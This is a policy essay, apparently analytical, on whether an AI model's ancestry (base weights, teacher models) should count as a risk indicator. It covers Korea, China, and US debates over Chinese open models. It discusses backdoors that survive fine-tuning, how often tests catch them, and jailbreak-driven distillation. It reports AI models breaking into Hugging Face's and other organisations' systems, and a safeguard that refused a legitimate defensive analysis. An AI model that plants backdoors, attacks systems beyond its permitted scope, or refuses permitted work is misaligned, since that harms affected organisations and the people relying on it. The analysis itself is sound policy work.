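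Two Korean professors quoted by Digital Today disagree about whether borrowed weights should matter. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argues that a country needs the right and the ability to modify and operate a model, and can have both without building the model from scratch. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University argues that a sovereign model must carry no risk of technological dependence, because the government wants to use it in core national infrastructure.

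Kyung-jeon Lee has the better argument about models already in use, because Alibaba cannot withdraw an encoder that Naver has downloaded. But the Korean government is also paying for the ability to build the next model if foreign developers stop publishing theirs, and fine-tuning develops only part of that ability. Testing the finished model cannot measure that ability, because a skilled team and a team that copied someone else's weights could get the same score. The ban on borrowed weights therefore suits the contest's purpose well, though it is a poor guide to whether a model is safe.

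### The contest after January

The government replaced Naver with Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people. Motif trained its Motif 3 model from scratch, and Kan and colleagues call it the best open model from outside China. They estimate that the computing, including experiments, would cost about $15 million at current prices. Yet on 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

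According to 서 (2026), in the iNews24 article *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, the ministry allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert review and 25 to user tests. After the first round, it had raised the marks related to independence and practical use from 10 to 15, and its ten outside experts checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence. Motif scored 11.9 out of 25 on the main international benchmark, compared with an average of 9.48 for the four teams. Lower marks elsewhere could cancel that lead of about 2.4 points, and Kan and colleagues report that Motif came last with both the experts and the users.

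Kan and colleagues also heard that reviewers worried foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad. If that is true, the reviewers were judging ownership as well as ancestry, and a model with no foreign ancestors could still seem not Korean enough. Kan and colleagues find the worry puzzling because the contest requires teams to publish their technology anyway. But foreign investors could still move the company's staff and future work abroad.

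Reports differ on whether the ministry will choose the final two teams at the end of 2026 (Herald Economy, *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’*, 2026) or in early 2027 (박, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*, 2026).

### China's rule on base models

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a company to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that a large app store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT two weeks before the measures took effect. The operator told the developers that they lacked the permits required under earlier rules.

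TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the rule on ancestry in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Clause 6(a) required a company that based its service on a third party's foundation model to use one filed with the authorities.

The clause did not mention nationality, so it excluded an unfiled Chinese model as well as Meta's Llama. But foreign developers had more trouble filing. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends For 2026*, China does not expressly prohibit foreign AI services, though only an entity based in China can submit an algorithm filing.

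Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a commentary from the time, warned that the clause would hurt the many Chinese startups that used Llama 2, though it noted that companies could still use unfiled models for research. It also suggested that the government might want to keep China from depending on American models as it had on American semiconductors. The security requirements were not legally binding, but companies had good reason to follow them because they were the only detailed official guide to the required assessment.

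The clause also applied only to a model's immediate parent. If a Chinese company filed a model made from Llama and had it approved, a second company could build on that model without breaking the rule.

### The current standard

China's current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and does not contain the clause on filed foundation models (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, although regulators use it to support the filing process.

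Under the standard, a provider "should" tell users which foundation model it uses, but assessors treat this as optional. The provider must publish summary information about its models and algorithms, but this summary might not identify the foundation model. It must also regularly inspect its model for backdoors and deal with any it finds, whatever country the weights came from. This inspection requirement addresses the risk more directly than a list of approved ancestors would, but no available method reliably finds every backdoor.

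Llama remained less convenient than an approved model after the clause was removed. According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, a company whose service directly calls a filed model can use a lighter procedure called registration, which does not require the safety assessment report needed for full filing. A company that ran its own copy of Llama for the public would presumably need full filing, and it is unclear whether regulators would approve the service.

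Many companies use the lighter procedure. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) counts 796 filed services and 481 registered applications or functions by the end of February 2026. Regulators announced 72 more filings and 49 more registrations for March and April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

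Approval can matter even when a model does not serve the public. Under the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026), an organisation can recover up to half the cost of a contract for AI models, capped at 5 million yuan. The subsidy covers models on an organisation's own servers, but only if the national regulator has the model service on file. A hospital could therefore lose the subsidy by paying for a privately installed model that is not on file. The US General Services Administration's June draft also favoured some models over others, but openly based that preference on the developer's country.

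### How approval can shape the weights

Chinese regulators do test behaviour. The current standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, among them incitement to overthrow the socialist system. At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of all these risks. This threshold applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company cannot pass by relying only on filters. Under Guangzhou's guide, companies are asked for test accounts both with and without additional moderation.

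This gives developers a reason to train political restrictions into the weights, so anyone who later downloads the model also gets the restrictions. The 2024 document contained the same definition of direct output, and DeepSeek could have consulted it before releasing R1. The definition is therefore a plausible reason for the censorship in R1's weights, though this does not prove that it was DeepSeek's reason.

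The tests also discourage blanket refusal. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and at most 5% of those on another, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A stock answer that follows the official position, like those R1 gave to most censored questions, would meet the 5% limit better than a refusal.

Filing gives the state more than a test of answers alone would. Officials can examine how a company selected its training data and whether it searched for backdoors, and they have a company within China's jurisdiction that they can order to fix a problem. They can also assess one model and let hundreds of applications rely on the result, but only while those applications leave the model unchanged.

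## Risk indicator or stand-in for nationality: the arguments

The American debate over Chinese models intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. US officials accused Moonshot of copying American models and discussed restricting Chinese ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025, which would have cut off American access without a licence. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked the plan, but some of them had since left the government.

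### The case for considering ancestry

Representatives John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino chair the two House committees that investigated Anysphere and Airbnb. In their April letter to Airbnb (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), they argue that Chinese models censor their answers and have weak safeguards. They also argue that companies using the models through a developer's own interface may send data to a firm that Chinese law can compel to share it. On safeguards, they cite NIST's tests of DeepSeek and a Cisco test in which DeepSeek-R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts.

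They then conclude that Alibaba's Qwen must have "identical structural vulnerabilities" because Alibaba is subject to the same political rules. This treats ancestry as a stand-in for nationality, since their evidence comes from a different company's models. Other tests contradict the conclusion. Chinese models differ widely in how often they repeat official positions, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well.

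The letter's questions are better than its argument because their answers would separate risks that the label "Chinese" lumps together. The committees asked whether Airbnb ran each model on its own servers, and whether anyone had audited the weights for backdoors or deliberately weakened safeguards.

A stronger argument, from security researchers, is that tests can miss hidden behaviour. Verma and Patel warn in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that backdoors are nearly invisible to code review and software bills of materials. A list of a model's ancestors at least shows who could have planted one. Retraining may not remove a backdoor. Chang and colleagues cite 2020 research by Kurita, Michel and Neubig, who altered a model's weights so that a backdoor survived later fine-tuning.

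Ancestry is most useful once someone has found a flaw. A carmaker that discovers a faulty part uses its records to find every car that contains it. A regulator with records of model ancestry could likewise find the products built on a compromised checkpoint and warn their users.

The comparison with a car recall works less well for the repair. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter that NVIDIA and many other companies signed, concedes that modified versions of open models are "difficult to trace or reverse". A regulator could order companies to stop using a model but could not retrieve every copy. A car either contains the faulty part or does not, whereas retraining may have removed the flaw from some of a model's descendants, so the regulator would still have to test them.

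A recall also begins with a demonstrated defect and covers every product with the defective part, whatever its brand. The comparison therefore supports recording every ancestor, including American ones, but it does not support excluding Chinese ancestors before anyone has found a defect.

The chairmen are also concerned about dependence on Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) quotes an estimate that these models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. Dependence is a reason to care about ancestry even if every Chinese model is safe, but it is an argument about industrial strategy.

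### The case against judging by origin

Critics of origin rules argue that nationality predicts neither what a model inherits nor what its developer intended. The evidence supports them on inheritance. Whether a trait survives depends on how a developer derived the new model, and jailbreaks carried over to descendants of both American and Chinese models.

They have a weaker case on intent. The chairmen's letter cites a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist state intelligence work. The law is a reason to think a Chinese supplier more likely to face pressure to plant a backdoor, but it does not show that any supplier has planted one. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no country-specific backdoors. That is mildly reassuring about R1, though the search could have missed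 a well-hidden backdoor.

Critics also point out that a company can keep its data from a foreign developer by running the model itself. In an article for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer who also works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI, raises the fair question of how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on local servers, or a startup that improves such a model.

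In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) objects that local hosting protects only against threats from the network or the host. A model that runs an agent could use the agent's tools to do damage without sending anything to its developer. Kaplan is right that isolation from the developer is not enough for an agent that can send email or change files. However, the remedy is to restrict and monitor what the agent can do, and an American model in the same position needs that too.

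Origin rules can also miss dangerous behaviour by models from trusted countries. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Just Security's article, Hugging Face first asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards mistook the request for a hacking attempt. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own servers. Anthropic later reported that its models had attacked three organisations. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would not have stopped these attacks, and would have denied Hugging Face the model it used to respond. The incidents show that models from American developers can be dangerous, but not that American models are riskier in general.

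The Chinese government's main complaint is discrimination. China's commerce ministry called national security a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. China's own approval system for public AI services also puts foreign developers at a disadvantage.

### A worked example

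A calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that a suspect ancestor has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor and that 60% of backdoors survive derivation. Suppose also that 0.1% of models without a suspect ancestor contain a backdoor. The descendant's chance of having inherited one is

0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012,

or 1.2%, twelve times the base rate. Now suppose that it passes a test that catches 80% of backdoors and never flags a clean model. The chance that it has a backdoor anyway is

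(0.012 × 0.2) / (0.012 × 0.2 + 0.988) ≈ 0.0024,

or 0.24%. For a model without a suspect ancestor, the same calculation gives 0.02%. The test makes both models look much safer, but the descendant is still about twelve times as likely to have a backdoor.

Ancestry therefore remains informative after the test, though it may no longer affect the decision. The two models' probabilities of having a backdoor now differ by about 0.22 percentage points. If a backdoor would cost the buyer $10 million, the suspect ancestor adds about $22,000 to the expected loss. The buyer should reject the descendant only if the added expense and trouble of using an equally good alternative amount to less than that. For an electricity grid, where the damage could reach billions, the same difference would justify a far more expensive alternative.

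All of this depends on the 2%, which nobody has measured. The table shows what happens when only that number changes.

| Assumed chance of a backdoor in the ancestor | Descendant before the test | Descendant after passing | Risk compared with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 1.3% | About 60 times as high |
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.24% | About 12 times as high |
| 0.17% | 0.1% | 0.02% | The same |

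An official who believes the first row and a developer who believes the last can agree on every experiment about survival and still disagree about the policy. The lack of a known case doesn't settle the dispute either. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site Rest of World, reports that none has been documented in any major Chinese model. But even with a perfect test, researchers would need clean results from about 150 independently developed ancestors to rule out a backdoor rate of 2% with 95% confidence. With the 80% test, they would need about 190. Even a clean record would not guarantee a low rate in future, because a government could order its first backdoor at any time.

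The example may also understate the value of ancestry, because it assumes that the test works equally well on every backdoor. A state with skilled engineers would probably hide one better than a careless or amateur attacker. If the test caught only 20% of the suspect ancestor's backdoors, a descendant that passed would still have about a 0.96% chance of containing one, or 48 times the chance for other models. Buyers for sensitive systems therefore have good reason to consider a supplier's skill and motives, even if the model has passed every test.

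The 2% in the example applies to one ancestor, not to every model from the same country. An unknown American uploader of merged models might deserve a higher figure than Alibaba.

### Distillation in the other direction

US officials have also accused Chinese companies of training on American models. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum about this, NSTM-4. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes the memorandum's claim that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks to extract capabilities. Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the White House promised to share information with American developers and help them detect such use. Just Security's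 *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that, the day before the memorandum, a House committee advanced a bill to list those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory, AA26-251A, that names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies say that DeepSeek generated training data with 12 American models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and that Moonshot used 18 to train Kimi K2 and K3. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the companies sent requests through cloud providers and intermediaries that hid who was asking.

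The general accusation is better supported than some of its details. Toner (2026), a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. But Chan reports that Beijing has dismissed the claims, and Moonshot denies having distilled Kimi K3 from other models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Just Security in the summer, thought Anthropic's Fable 5 had probably come out too late for K3 to have been distilled from it.

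If teacher models count as ancestors, these Chinese models are partly American. A rule could still exclude them for the Chinese part of their ancestry. But its supporters would have to explain why training on some text from DeepSeek makes an American product suspect, when training on billions of tokens from American models did not make DeepSeek trustworthy.

The White House's possible answer is that distillation can strip away a model's guardrails while copying its abilities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports this warning from Kratsios. NIST's jailbreak tests of DeepSeek fit this account, since R1 refused less reliably than the American models it may have learned from.

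That answer also weakens the case against models trained on text that DeepSeek generated. If Claude's refusals did not reach DeepSeek through text, regulators cannot assume that DeepSeek's faults reach every such model. They would have to check the text itself for problems such as the censored answers that probably affected the distilled Llama model.

If teacher models don't count as ancestors, a ban on products trained on DeepSeek's outputs needs another reason. One might be to deny DeepSeek income, but developers can download its weights and generate text without paying it. Another might be to punish DeepSeek for copying American models, but the penalty would fall mainly on American developers who took no part in the copying.

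The advisory treats distillation as "a legitimate and useful technique", in the words of Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Most American developers agree. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it "fundamental to intelligence", according to The New Stack. The agencies object to how the Chinese companies obtained the outputs, through disguised accounts and against the developers' terms. Permission matters in a dispute about theft, but it doesn't affect whether the student is safe, since the same text has the same effect with or without permission. Just Security's article on regulation recommends taking such complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property.

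### Four policies compared

| Policy | Risk it addresses | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on hosting and updates | Data reaching a foreign developer, or that developer changing or switching off the model | Harmful behaviour already in the weights | Checks of servers, contracts and update channels |
| Tests of the finished model | Insecure code, weak safeguards and political slant, from any source | Many backdoors with unknown triggers | Skilled testers, and new tests after each update |
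| Disclosure that triggers closer testing | Inherited faults and, to some extent, backdoors | Ancestors that a supplier hides or does not know about | Record-keeping, and a disadvantage for honest suppliers |
| Open exclusion by country | Dependence on a rival state, and pressure from that state on its developers | Faults in models from permitted countries | Higher prices, fewer choices and a reason to hide ancestry |

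Rules on hosting are the most direct way to protect data. In 2025 the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. No host can honestly guarantee that a model has no backdoor, so only the liability condition seems workable. Even that might discourage hosts from offering Chinese models at all, which would amount to a ban. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models in August, separately from their plan for testing models before release.

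Companies that disagree about much else support testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would do little to stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whatever their country of origin. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so opposing a ban goes against its commercial interest, though it also wants a crackdown on distillation that would hurt the same rivals.

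Such tests can be quick. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, says that NIST's AI centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but that the results were not published for months. In 2026 the centre and its British counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3 within days. The number of descendants is a larger difficulty, because a test of K3 does not cover every product built from it. Amodei and the former official also want to test mainly for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A descendant that writes insecure code or avoids certain political subjects could pass, so buyers would need additional tests.

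Disclosure helps buyers decide where to direct that extra effort. Chang and colleagues suggest a bill of materials that records base checkpoints, teacher models, reward models and anyone who can update the product. A buyer could then check the supplier's claims as thoroughly as the risk requires. In the worked example, a second test that also caught 80% of backdoors, independently of the first, would reduce the descendant's chance of having a backdoor from 0.24% to about 0.05%. But two tests that look for the same signs would miss many of the same backdoors, so the second should use a different method.

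Some people on each side of the debate might accept this approach. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Rest of World that developers can train out censorship and that labels can identify products built on Chinese models. Moolenaar and Garbarino have softened their position. House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes their July call for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". Disclosure could provide those safeguards without a general ban, as long as models with a disclosed Chinese ancestor are tested rather than automatically rejected.

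Open exclusion is the only one of the four policies that directly reduces dependence on Chinese developers, but it is also the most expensive for users. Zhang cites a CNBC report that Chinese models have handled more than 30% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since February 2026, and as much as 46%. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want a choice of models, so the share across American business is probably lower. Schnapper-Casteras quotes a letter in which the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other signatories called losing access to such models "a tax on intelligence".

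America's allies could lose a backup as well as money. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that open models protect a country against losing access to closed American ones. If the United States also decides which foreign open models its allies may use, their access to both kinds of model depends on the same government.

A government can limit these drawbacks by applying the exclusion only to its own purchases. Schnapper-Casteras, who opposes a ban on private use, accepts that federal agencies have wide freedom to decline particular products. A buyer may reasonably reject a model on a suspicion that would not justify banning it for everyone else. The government should also state its reason openly. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says the argument against AI capability in "the wrong state's hands" may be correct as US policy but is not a safety argument. Suppliers who know the aim is strategic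 can at least stop trying to satisfy it with security tests.

An exclusion limited to a publisher's own products is easy to enforce, because officials need only the publisher's name. Extending it to descendants of those products requires the same records and fingerprint tests as a disclosure rule, but suppliers will cooperate less, because a supplier that would lose a contract by naming Qwen has a good reason to leave it out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that restricting access may reduce visibility without reducing risk proportionately.
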